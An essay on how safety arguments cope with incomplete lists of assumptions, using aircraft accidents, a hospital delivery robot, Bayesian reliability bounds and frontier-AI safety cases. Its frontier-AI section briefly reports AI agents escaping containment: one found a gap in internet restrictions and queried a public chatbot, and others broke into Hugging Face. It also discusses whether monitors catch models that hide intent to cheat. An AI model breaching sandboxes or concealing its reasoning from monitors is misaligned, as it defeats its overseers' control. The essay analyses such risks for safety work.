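Downer's main opponents are researchers who think that warning signs precede nearly all disasters. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that unheeded warnings had preceded them. He called disasters "failures of foresight". Later researchers tried to explain why organisations miss the signs, and Diane Vaughan described how people gradually come to accept them as normal. On this view, nearly every missing assumption was known to somebody, and the remedy is to listen better to warnings.

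Downer replies that many of these warnings are visible only in retrospect. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An investigator also starts from the accident and searches backwards, and so will find something that looks like a warning before almost any accident.

Suppose an airline receives 1,000 reports of small cracks in ten years, and one of them concerns the crack that later destroys an aircraft. After the accident, the investigator finds that report and asks why nobody acted. But for the mechanic who reads the reports as they arrive, each has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters, so the report is only weak evidence that an accident will follow.

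Hindsight is a good reason to distrust a general claim that "the signs were there", but less of a reason to discount documents written before the accident that asked for a specific action. Boeing's bulletin named the joint in 1987. The Nimrod log showed H73 as open while the aircraft was still flying. Neither record depends on an investigator's hindsight, although we might still ask how many other joints and hazards had a similar status and never caused harm. The investigators of the Heathrow accident report no comparable document, and half-century-old crashes caused by ice look like clear warnings mainly because we now know where the ice went.

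Turner seems right about Aloha and the Nimrod, and Downer's argument fits Heathrow better than his own example. The 737 MAX is in between. Before the first crash, nobody seems to have written down that false alarms would confuse the pilots in this particular way. After that crash, the authorities had a clear warning and acted on it, but not effectively enough to prevent the second.

### Why accident files can't give the proportions

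I chose the four aircraft accidents to illustrate the classes, so they can't be used to estimate how common each class is. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) uses past investigations of chemical plant accidents by the US Chemical Safety Board, where Kaszniak worked, to show how companies' hazard analyses had gone wrong. The hazards had remained "undetected or unappreciated", and these correspond roughly to unlisted and listed assumptions, respectively. The paper gives examples of these mistakes but doesn't count how often each kind occurs across a defined sample of accidents.

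As with Three Mile Island, any count would also depend on how specifically the researchers describe each hazard. The Heathrow hazard counts as known if "ice can block fuel" is a sufficient description, but as unknown if the description must include a sudden release of ice at the heat exchanger.

Even a perfect count of the accidents caused by unlisted hazards could make the lists look less complete than they were, because accidents are not a fair sample of assumptions. Suppose an engineering team faces 100 dangerous conditions and lists 90 of them. It controls the listed ones well, so only one leads to an accident, while five of the ten unlisted ones do. Investigators then find that the analysis had missed the hazard in five accidents out of six. Judged by these accidents alone, the list looks hopeless, although it contained 90% of the dangers and probably prevented many other accidents.

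Investigators also never find the cause of some accidents. If flight 243 had disappeared into the Pacific, nobody could have classified it. The accidents later traced to ice in the fuel were recorded as "cause unknown" until the B-52 crash. Unknown assumptions may therefore be more common among unexplained accidents than among those investigators can classify.

The largest gap in accident files is the assumptions that were left out but did no harm. Suppose two robot teams each had two collisions because of assumptions missing from their registers. One team left out 20 assumptions in total, and the other left out 2,000, nearly all of them harmless, such as the colour of the corridor walls. The accident files would still record two collisions for each team.

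## What a safety argument can claim from an incomplete register

Neither team can tell from its collisions how many assumptions it left out, but both have to decide whether the robot runs tomorrow. They need to state what their argument establishes in a way that would still be true if the register is missing an assumption. People disagree about how much such an argument can claim, but their slogans make the disagreement look larger than it is.

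### How much a safety argument can establish

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich holds that nobody can prove safety in an open world. He argues that a system that works among people has to be cautious in unfamiliar situations, so it needs to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Programs that detect novelty usually compare a compact description of the present scene with descriptions of earlier ones. If the description omits the feature that makes the new scene dangerous, the new scene looks like an earlier one and no later calculation can tell them apart. For example, a camera behind the delivery robot's load might give the same picture of a short parcel and a long one. Dietterich sees no way to guarantee that a description keeps every feature that will matter.

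Dietterich's argument shows that a proof of safety can't rest on the robot recognising everything new. It doesn't apply to protections that work without recognising anything, such as making a robot too light and slow to hurt anyone. Narrower guarantees are also still worth proving. For example, programmers can prove that a program has no buffer overflow, a memory fault that attackers exploit, even though a caller can still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich suggests that researchers say openly that they prove safety only under assumptions, and measure progress by how much they reduce those assumptions.

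Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim much more than that for guaranteed-safe AI. Their certificate is valuable because it covers every case in the world model, including combinations nobody would think to test. In a set of safety case sketches, Anthropic calls a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" but still wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

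Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, treat "this system is acceptably safe" as a claim to fallible knowledge, which people can hold on good grounds even though it could turn out to be false. Their example is an AI system that predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a ventilator. High accuracy on past patients is good evidence, but it may not carry over to a hospital whose clinicians have not been trained to use the system. A system trained on patients in London might also misjudge patients in Tokyo. Kaas and Habli add that even a detailed description of the intended use shows only that the developers have dealt with certain risks.

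They also require that the belief come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Reading a stopped clock is not such a process, and hazard analysis may not be either. Anyone who believed that either hazard list for the car's collision avoidance system was complete would have been wrong, however careful the analysts were.

Calling a safety claim "fallible" is accurate, but the label applies to every engineered system, and a hospital manager can't learn from it what would make the claim false. Kaas and Habli's advice on communication is more helpful. They borrow the philosopher Paul Grice's standards of relevance, sufficient quantity, quality and clarity. By those standards, a register with 2,000 lines about wall colours is as poor as a five-line register that omits the walking person.

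All of these people could accept the same theorem about the robot, but they would disagree about how much of the danger lies in its premises. A proof removes most failures if they come mainly from faults in a program, but few if they come mainly from something nobody specified, as Bloomfield and Rushby report for modern aircraft. The mix of causes probably differs between fields, so a proof would prevent a larger share of failures in a library that encrypts messages than in a hospital robot.

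### Defeaters, and when to stop looking for them

Bloomfield and Rushby require more than fallible knowledge. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building safety cases, a reviewer can attach a defeater to any step, which is a reason that, if true, would undermine that step. For example, a reviewer might attach "the floor may be wet" to the step "braking slows the robot by at least 2 m/s every second". The engineers then argue for or against the defeater as they would any other claim. They may refute it with measurements, change the robot so that the defeater no longer applies, or accept it as a residual risk, which is a remaining risk that somebody has judged small enough. They keep refuted defeaters in the case so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

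This is a good defence against the habit of looking only for support, which Bloomfield and Rushby count among the main hazards of assurance work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their manifesto for the method, includes missing assumptions among the doubts that reduce confidence in a claim. But a missing assumption can reduce confidence only after somebody notices that it is missing.

A simple score has the same limitation. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probability", which pairs the number of defeaters the engineers have resolved with the number they have identified. Suppose the robot's engineers think of six defeaters and resolve them all, for a score of 6|6. They then ask the porter, who suggests two more, and they resolve one. The score is now 7|8, which looks worse, although the robot is safer and the engineers know more about it. A team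 could therefore keep a perfect score by not looking for more defeaters.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument good enough when it is *indefeasible*. In their main text, this means that "we cannot conceive of any new information" that would change the judgement, while in their summary of the method it means that "no credible new information" would do so. Rushby's earlier lectures also contain the strictest version, in which no new evidence at all would change the conclusion.

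Nobody can confirm the strictest version, because it covers all possible information, including facts the engineers have no words for. Even a well-measured claim could fail if it emerged that somebody had misread the gauge. The version that covers only what people can conceive is too easy to meet, since even the five-line register could have met it.

"Credible" is a sensible compromise, since it excludes the angelic forces that Hempel mentioned. But whoever decides what is credible will usually rely on the same knowledge that produced the list. Before the accident at Heathrow, an engineer could reasonably have thought it far-fetched that ice might block a heat exchanger. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is also hard to judge what is credible when choosing "design basis events", the worst cases that engineers design a plant to survive, such as "the largest credible tsunami". The tsunami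 at Fukushima was far higher than the one the plant's owner had prepared for.

The criterion is much more useful for rejecting an argument than for accepting one, because a single porter with a long parcel can show that the robot's argument isn't indefeasible, and no number of satisfied reviewers can prove that it is. The engineers could make their approval more informative by recording who tried to defeat the argument. For example, they might write that four engineers, the night cleaner, two porters and a nurse each spent an hour in the corridor looking for defeaters, and that the last three people found nothing new. A reader could then check whether this happened and see who was missing, perhaps a patient in a wheelchair.

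Listing residual risks doesn't solve the problem either. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to eliminate all but negligible ones, but nobody can judge a risk negligible until someone has described it. An entry such as "hazards we haven't thought of" would be honest, but nothing in the safety case could show how large that risk is.

### Wording the robot's claim

An obvious improvement on "the robot is safe" is "no collision while A1 to A5 hold", where A1 to A5 are the five lines of the original register. Unfortunately this is false, because the five lines omit the walking person. The engineers first have to turn what they have learned into lines, and slow the robot down so that it can still stop in time:

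- A1. The robot never travels faster than 0.8 m/s.
- A2. The brakes act within 0.2 s of the program's command.
- A3. Braking slows the robot by at least 2 m/s every second.
- A4. The sensor detects any person ahead at a distance of 2.0 m or more.
- A5. The robot's computer runs the program that the proof describes, and runs it as fast as the proof requires.
- A6. Nobody ahead approaches faster than 1.5 m/s.
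- A7. No load sticks out more than 0.5 m in front of the sensor at any time during a run.

The second line has changed as well. The old one assumed that braking begins within 0.3 s of detection, so it assumed that the program does its job. The engineers now prove that the program gives the command within 0.1 s, whatever else it is doing, and assume only that the brakes need no more than the other 0.2 s. The distance the robot needs at worst is

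$$0.8 \times 0.3 + \frac{0.8^2}{2 \times 2} + 1.5\left(0.3 + \frac{0.8}{2}\right) + 0.5 = 0.24 + 0.16 + 1.05 + 0.5 = 1.95 \text{ m},$$

which leaves 5 cm to spare. The engineers can now make three claims and keep them apart:

- *Proved.* In the model, if A1 to A7 hold, the robot comes to rest before it or its load touches a person ahead.
- *Argued from evidence.* A1 to A7 hold for this robot in this corridor during its working hours.
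- *Argued from evidence, and open-ended.* Nothing that the model leaves out uses up the remaining 5 cm.

The proof supports only the claim about the model. Measurements and inspections support the claim that A1 to A7 hold. Unlisted assumptions fall under the open-ended claim. Stating that claim separately stops readers from assuming that the proof covers it.

The open-ended claim resembles the catch-all assumption "nothing else interferes", but the engineers can test it in part. They can load the robot with the longest permitted parcel, set the brakes to the weakest permitted strength, and roll a dummy towards it at 1.5 m/s. If the final gap is 3 cm instead of the 5 cm the model predicts, something outside the model has reduced it by 2 cm. If the gap is 5 cm in a hundred runs, nothing outside the model changed it in those runs, though the test corridor may differ from the real one.

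The proof still shows that no fault in the braking logic can cause a collision while the seven lines hold and the model is adequate. That includes a fault that appears only when the sensor detects two people at once while a message arrives from the delivery desk. If the program's behaviour depends on 20 conditions that can each be on or off, the proof covers all 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about two years to test at one a minute. It also covers the case where the longest load, the weakest brakes and the fastest walker coincide.

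The conclusion does not rule out several kinds of accident. A nurse running to an emergency at 3 m/s violates A6, and the robot would need 3.0 m to stop in time. A person who steps out of a doorway 1 m ahead violates A4. A parcel that slides forward when the robot brakes violates A7, even if the porter loaded it correctly. The conclusion also covers only people ahead of the moving robot, so it does not apply to somebody who trips over the robot while it is parked.

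The separation also helps after an accident. If the robot's records show that A6 was false, the engineers need better evidence about how people move, or a slower robot. If all seven lines were true and the robot still hit somebody ahead of it, the fault probably lies in what the model leaves out, so they should look for a new variable before they retest the program. They can't excuse the collision by blaming an unspecified disturbance, because the collision counts directly against the open-ended claim.

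### Needing less from the register

Engineers can make a safety argument less dependent on a complete list, but each way of doing so adds an assumption of its own.

The people making a safety argument can change the world to be more like their model by restricting the operating domain, which is the set of stated conditions under which people may run the system. Suppose the hospital lets the robot run only between 1 and 5 a.m., in a service corridor with locked doors, with every parcel in a lidded box behind the sensor. The box removes questions about how long parcels are and how they shift, and the doors keep out visitors, children and most running nurses. The corridor is now much closer to a closed world, but the robot is idle for 20 hours a day.

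The argument now assumes that everyone respects the boundary, although somebody may prop a door open or strap a drip stand to the lid. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people adapt to systems and use them in ways the designers didn't intend. The new hours also bring new hazards, because the night cleaner may be mopping then. Developers of general-purpose AI are the least able to take this approach, because they don't know what other companies will build with their models. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave much of the analysis to the people who build each application, and would have developers examine representative uses.

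Engineers can also monitor the listed assumptions while the system runs. Leveson's *leading indicators* are signs, detectable before an accident, that an assumption behind a safety argument is weakening or has become false. For A3, the robot could record how quickly it slows at every ordinary stop. If its brakes weaken by 0.02 m/s² a week, an alarm at 2.2 m/s² gives the engineers ten weeks before A3 becomes false. A spilled drink can make A3 false without warning, so the robot also needs a check that works within seconds and a safe state to fall back on, such as stopping and calling a technician.

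Indicators for listed assumptions don't cover unlisted ones, but a well-chosen measurement can reveal trouble from many causes. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to checking an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Engineers judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without modelling everything inside it. Relying on such measurements adds the assumption that people interpret them correctly, and at Three Mile Island they misinterpreted the water level. Falling back to a safe state also assumes that the state is safe, but a robot that stops in a corridor during an evacuation obstructs the people leaving.

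Another option is to limit the harm, whatever its cause. A 40 kg robot travelling at 0.8 m/s has 12.8 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 80 joules at 2 m/s. At the lower speed and with a soft front, it would probably do little more than bump a healthy adult, whether the brakes had failed or the model had lacked a variable. Bloomfield and Rushby give a better example, the fear that a civil reactor might explode like a bomb. One could calculate that a melting core is very unlikely to form a critical mass, but it is much more convincing to show that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material for such an explosion.

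Such protections assume that harm can come only through the route they block, but a 60 kg load raises the robot's energy to 32 joules, a box with a sharp corner may stick out past the soft front, and a frail patient might fall after a light touch. A protection can also create hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers who add a fire suppression system must then consider what happens when it fails. They recommend several protections of different kinds, but caution that engineers cannot simply assume these will fail independently, and that it is hard to say how much safety the variety adds.

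### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an "inability" argument, which is an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, in this case cyberattacks. The argument rests on two claims, that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting and that it "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". The second claim includes attacks nobody has invented yet, so it is close to a catch-all assumption, and tests on known attacks are weak evidence for it.

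Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment of this case with seven components needs 99.3% confidence in each component to give 95% confidence overall, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They thought developers would find this very hard to reach. The calculation covers only the components that somebody wrote down, so a missing one would lower the overall confidence further. To find what is missing, they recommend challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers inevitably have blind spots. They also used language models instead of a panel of human experts to estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but similar models may well overlook the same things.

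*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) drew its defeaters from a review of the list attached to an earlier Google DeepMind case, a group brainstorm, and further doubts noted during drafting. Reusing an earlier list saves work but can carry over its gaps, and nobody can tell from the finished table whether a brainstorm with different people would have added more defeaters.

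Some of the defeaters remain open, and the document warns readers not to treat an open defeater as evidence that the case will fail. That warning is fair but incomplete. The fire hazard in the Nimrod's log was also open, so somebody has to be responsible for closing each defeater.

The same case relies more on control and other safeguards than on inability. Many defeaters that would be fatal to an inability argument are therefore less serious, and according to the document there is a strong case for dropping that argument altogether. The safeguards are similar to the soft front on the robot. One dangerous ability that nobody tested is enough to defeat an inability argument, but a good safeguard may work whichever ability the model uses. The case now depends much more on the safeguards having no unlisted weakness.

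*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds earlier work on alignment safety cases valuable for thinking about deployment risks, but argues that developers need to consider safety throughout a system's life. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) has since applied the idea to training. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If so, the assumptions listed for one model may be a poor guide to those needed for the next.

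The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They advise developers to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, and "all services that the model could touch", which requires someone to list those services first. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that shortly before the guidelines came out, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. His outline of the guidelines includes an item on "Residual risk completeness", and he adds that he continues to worry about "the enumeration pattern", presumably the practice of listing dangers and treating the list as complete. He calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to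 a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Some of the guidelines could help with dangers that nobody has listed. Colleagues are to write dissents in advance, describing how a run might go wrong. Several senior managers review each case, and each can veto the run, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. An experienced manager could use a veto to act on unease that she can't yet turn into a defeater, provided the rules don't require her to state one.

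By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also says that the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. Several of its measures correspond to the ways of strengthening the robot's argument, and each seems to add an assumption:

| What OpenAI describes | Counterpart for the robot | Assumption it adds |
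|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models with no live internet access | The locked service corridor | No route to the internet remains open |
| Monitoring what models reason and do | Recording how quickly the robot slows | A model's visible reasoning and actions reveal what it is trying to do |
| Several layers of protection, in case one fails | A soft front as well as brakes | A capable model can't get past several layers in the same way |

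OpenAI tests the assumption about the internet by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. This is a better way to look for escape routes than brainstorming, because the models doing the looking resemble the systems that might escape. But a failed attempt shows only that those models didn't find a way out in the time they had. The assumption about monitoring is weaker, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

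Outsiders have begun to examine that assumption. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert the company's safeguards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that the assessors get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. But Apollo has said its published reports will include the questions it couldn't assess, so readers will have at least a partial list of gaps from people who didn't build the system.

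## Putting numbers on what the register leaves out

A list of questions an assessor couldn't answer shows where some of the gaps are, but not how much risk they carry. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2013) sees no way to prove that engineers have found every hazard, and concludes that they need some measure of their confidence in having done so. The register can't supply that measure, so it has to come from other evidence, such as how often similar arguments have been wrong or how the system behaves in use.

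Strigini (2021) argues that some requirements are numerical, such as a limit on extra road deaths per year, so somebody has to check whether the engineering effort is likely to meet them. He is replying to engineers who say "don't make up numbers!" and advise spending the effort on hazard analysis and good design instead.

### A safety argument that may be wrong

In June 2023 Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher on software reliability, spoke about this to the International Federation for Information Processing's working group 10.4, which studies dependable computing. In his slides, *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023), he starts with a good argument that a system fails at most once in a million missions, and asks what risk a passenger should assume given that the argument may be wrong.

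Let $p_L$ be the probability that the argument is right, $q_L$ the highest failure probability it then allows, and $q_H$ the highest failure probability if it is wrong. A mission can fail in either case, so the overall probability is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le p_L\, q_L + (1-p_L)\, q_H.$$

The limit still holds if the probability that the argument is right is higher than $p_L$, because that only moves weight from the larger number to the smaller.

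With $p_L = 0.9$, $q_L$ at one in a million and $q_H$ at one in a thousand, the first term is 0.0000009 and the second is 0.0001. The total is about 1.0 in 10,000, a hundred times what the argument claims, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Changing one figure at a time shows which kinds of work would help:

| Change to the starting figures | Limit per mission |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 in 10,000 |
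| A stronger result, with $q_L$ at one in a billion | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| More confidence in the argument, with $p_L$ at 0.99 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| A better worst case, with $q_H$ at one in 10,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| No idea how bad a wrong argument could be, so $q_H$ is 1 | 1 in 10 |

Improving the theorem a thousandfold makes no visible difference. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) give wrong assumptions and omissions in the hazard analysis as reasons an argument might be wrong. An assumption missing from the register therefore counts toward $1-p_L$, the probability that the argument is wrong.

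Averaging the risk across aircraft types seems useful even though each type either has a dangerous flaw or doesn't. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example. Suppose 90% of newly certified models crash at most once in ten million flights and the other 10% crash once in a hundred. Someone who boards a new model, knowing nothing else about it, accepts a risk of up to about one in a thousand. That seems the right figure for deciding whether to board, although no model in the example crashes at that rate.

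The practical advice is to add backup claims, which are more modest and easier to be sure of. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers are 90% sure that it seriously injures somebody at most once in a million runs. They also argue that, even if that is wrong, its low speed and soft front keep the risk to one in a thousand, and they are 95% sure of this. If both claims are wrong, assume the worst. The limit is then

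$$0.9 \times 10^{-6} + 0.1 \times (0.95 \times 10^{-3} + 0.05 \times 1) \approx 0.005,$$

or one in 200. Without the backup it would be one in ten. Most of what remains comes from the 5% doubt about the backup, so it is again the doubt that the engineers should work on.

Regulators have reasoned like this informally. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England was required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted that figure. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in one in 10,000 justifies treating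 one in 1,000 as certain. With $q_H$ at 1, that step is valid only for someone who is 99.91% sure of the stronger claim, and nobody had recorded how sure they were.

### What a record of safe missions adds

Every safe mission makes it less likely that the argument was badly wrong. Bayes' rule can show how much less likely, but an expert normally has to supply a prior distribution first, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before any missions. Few people can do that honestly. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only one or two beliefs from the expert, such as "90% sure that the system is sound", and then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic answer.

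To keep the calculation simple, suppose a sound system never fails and a flawed one fails with probability $q$ on each mission. If $p$ is the prior probability that the system is sound, then after $n$ missions without failure, the probability that the next one fails is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,(1-q)^n\, q}{p + (1-p)\,(1-q)^n}.$$

The fraction without the last $q$ is the probability that the system is flawed and has been lucky so far. Nobody knows $q$, so the method tries every value. With $p = 0.9$ and 5,000 safe missions:

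| If flawed, the system fails once in | Chance that it survives 5,000 missions | Chance that the system is flawed, given the record | Chance that the next mission fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missions | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 missions | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.7 in a million |
| 4,800 missions | 35% | 3.8% | 7.9 in a million |
| 100,000 missions | 95% | 9.6% | 1.0 in a million |

A serious flaw would almost certainly have caused a failure by now, and a very slight one adds little risk. The worst case is a flaw between these that causes about one failure in 4,800 missions. This puts the worst-case chance of failure on the next mission at about 8 in a million, down from one in ten before the first mission. If even a sound system might fail once in a million missions, the figure rises to about 9 in a million.

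Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that the method only has to consider a single value of $q$ at a time, because spreading the doubt over many values never gives a worse prediction than the worst single value. They also warn against a prior that only looks cautious. Suppose the assessor assumes that, if the system is flawed, every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A flawed system would then fail on half its missions on average. But after 5,000 safe missions, the predicted chance of failure on the next one is about 4 in a billion. This is 1,800 times lower than the worst case, because the prior placed almost all the doubt on failure rates that the record has ruled out.

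The result also depends heavily on setting $p$ to 0.9. With $p$ at 0.5, the worst case after 5,000 missions is 56 in a million, and with $p$ at 0.99 it is 0.7 in a million. By the usual calculation, the 5,000 missions alone show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below one in 1,670, or about 600 in a million.

The 0.9 needs to be justified, and Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence. One is how many of an organisation's similar products turned out to have no faults. The other is how many faults the organisation's checks usually catch, compared with how many faults it usually makes. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues work on the first in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, using the operating experience of earlier systems. Both sources have problems, because a product with a long clean record may still contain a fault,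 and the new product may differ from the old ones in a way that matters. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that the general evidence needed is not widely available.

The worst-case chance of failure on the next mission falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of safe missions, so reaching one in a million would take about 39,000 of them. Predictions over a longer future are weaker. After 5,000 safe missions, the worst-case chance of at least one failure in the next 5,000 is about 2.6%, and over an unlimited future it returns to the original 10%. This favors introducing a new system in small numbers and adding more as the record grows, so that most of the uncertainty is resolved while few people are exposed. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping".

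### What has to stay the same

The calculation holds only under conditions that are themselves assumptions, and the engineers should put them in the register:

- The system stays the same. After a software update, the earlier missions are evidence about a different program.
- The missions to come have the same mixture of circumstances as the missions in the record.
- The outcome of one mission doesn't affect the next, except through whether the system is flawed.
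- Somebody notices every failure.

The second condition is the hardest to keep in an open world. Suppose the robot makes its 5,000 runs with short parcels, and then the hospital changes supplier, so that one run in 50 carries a load long enough to hit somebody. The old runs provide no evidence about long loads. If the engineers' 10% doubt was about whether the robot copes with such loads, the risk on the next run is back to 0.1 × 1/50, or one in 500, even though no component of the robot has changed. That is about 250 times the figure they had calculated.

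Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a claim of having no faults transfers to a new place better than a failure rate does. A program with no faults is safe however often each situation comes up, so the 0.9 can still hold when those frequencies change. But it holds only if the range of situations stays the same, and the new supplier changed the range.

The missions may also be less varied than you would expect from their number. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when tests may resemble each other. A very long run of successes could then plausibly mean either that the system has no faults or that the tests were so similar that passing one meant passing them all. Five thousand runs at 3 a.m. in the same empty corridor could easily be that similar.

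The simple version of the claim no longer holds after one failure, because the system can't be one that never fails. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength, since operators who learn of a design fault normally take the product out of service and start again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to records that contain failures. If the assessor has stated too little in advance, a single failure counts as extremely strong evidence that the software is almost completely unreliable. Confidence can recover with further safe operation only if the assessor gave probabilities for several ranges of failure rate beforehand.

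### How many future surprises will be new in kind

Missions without a failure still produce information. Suppose that in those 5,000 runs the hospital staff logged 400 surprises that hurt nobody, such as a door opening into the robot's path or a child sitting on the lid. They sort the surprises into kinds and find 20 kinds that came up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a kind not yet on the list is

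$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{surprises logged}} = \frac{20}{400} = 5\%.$$

Of the 400 surprises in the log, 20 are the only one of their kind. Each of these would have been a new kind of surprise to someone who had seen only the other 399. If the next surprise comes from the same source as the rest, it should therefore be a new kind about 5% of the time. This estimate could easily be off by a couple of percentage points by chance.

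*The Voice of Optimization* (2018) traces the Good–Turing method to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. Turing wanted to check only some of the possible words, so he needed to know how likely an unchecked word was to turn up. Applied to hazards, the method estimates how often the missing ones will occur, whereas the two-team overlap estimate, which also uses repeats, estimates how many are missing. The frequency is usually closer to what an operator needs, because even a thousand missing kinds of hazard may hardly ever occur.

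By this estimate, 8% of runs bring a surprise and 5% of those surprises are new, so the staff can expect a new kind of surprise about once in 250 runs. This helps in deciding whether to keep a technician on call, but it gives very little information about serious accidents.

Suppose an unseen kind of event seriously injures somebody once in 100,000 runs, ten times the one-in-a-million target. There is a 95% chance that it didn't happen in the first 5,000 runs. It would make up only about one in 8,000 surprises, so its existence would change the true 5% share of new surprises by about a hundredth of a percentage point. That difference is too small to detect in a log of this size. The method also doesn't account for how harmful an event is. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, a natural estimate gives the same probability to all kinds that appeared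 equally often, so a harmless event and a near-fatal one, each seen once, get the same estimate.

Counting only severe events doesn't help much. The log contains none, so the estimated rate is zero, but the upper limit the log supports is again one in 1,670 runs.

The estimate also depends on how finely people sort hazards. If the staff count a wet patch and a waxed patch as one kind, fewer kinds will have come up only once and the estimate will fall, although the floor is no safer. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest a practical rule for AI agents, that a failure is new if no existing fix would deal with it. Under this rule, sorting failures differently doesn't change the count unless it changes what the fixes cover.

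The main contribution of Li and colleagues is a rule for when to stop testing. A developer who recalculates an ordinary estimate after every test, and stops the first time it looks low enough, will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure on the next task, and this limit stays valid however often she checks it. If she asks for 95% confidence and a threshold of 1%, then in at least 95% of such testing campaigns she will stop only when that chance is below 1%.

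The method works like a gambler betting against the claim that this chance is still 1% or more. In a simplified version, each test that shows nothing new multiplies the gambler's money by 1.01, and a new kind of failure takes 99% of it. If the claim were true, the gambler couldn't expect to profit, so multiplying the money by 20 is good evidence that the claim is false. That takes about 300 tests in a row with nothing new. The full method allows for early failures by letting new bets start at every step. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, it gave tighter limits than simple Good–Turing calculations.

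Li and colleagues also prove that the chance of a new kind of failure can never rise as testing goes on, assuming the tasks always come from the same source. Their extension lets developers test on a different mixture of tasks from the one users will bring, but the users' mixture still has to stay fixed. When users find a new purpose for an agent, or a company connects it to a new tool, the chance can jump. Their method also counts all failures equally, whether an agent deletes a database or installs a bad package.

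*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the idea in another way. It estimates how often a deployed machine-learning system will face situations for which it has too little data, not just those for which it has none. This change is sensible because having seen a wet floor once is hardly better than never having seen one. Designers could use the estimate to decide when the system should decline to answer.

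### Unknown scenarios on the road

The car industry's standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing has broken, for example because low sun blinds a camera. The standard's term for such a circumstance is "triggering condition". According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a manufacturer has to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones is "sufficiently low".

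This is a more realistic aim than a complete list. The standard gives engineers a list of scenario factors to start their search. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) notes that the standard also recommends exploratory methods such as STPA where people don't understand well enough how the car and its surroundings interact. ISO (2022) devotes one clause to evaluating the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. A later clause covers what to watch for once the cars are on the road, so the manufacturer's argument stays open even then.

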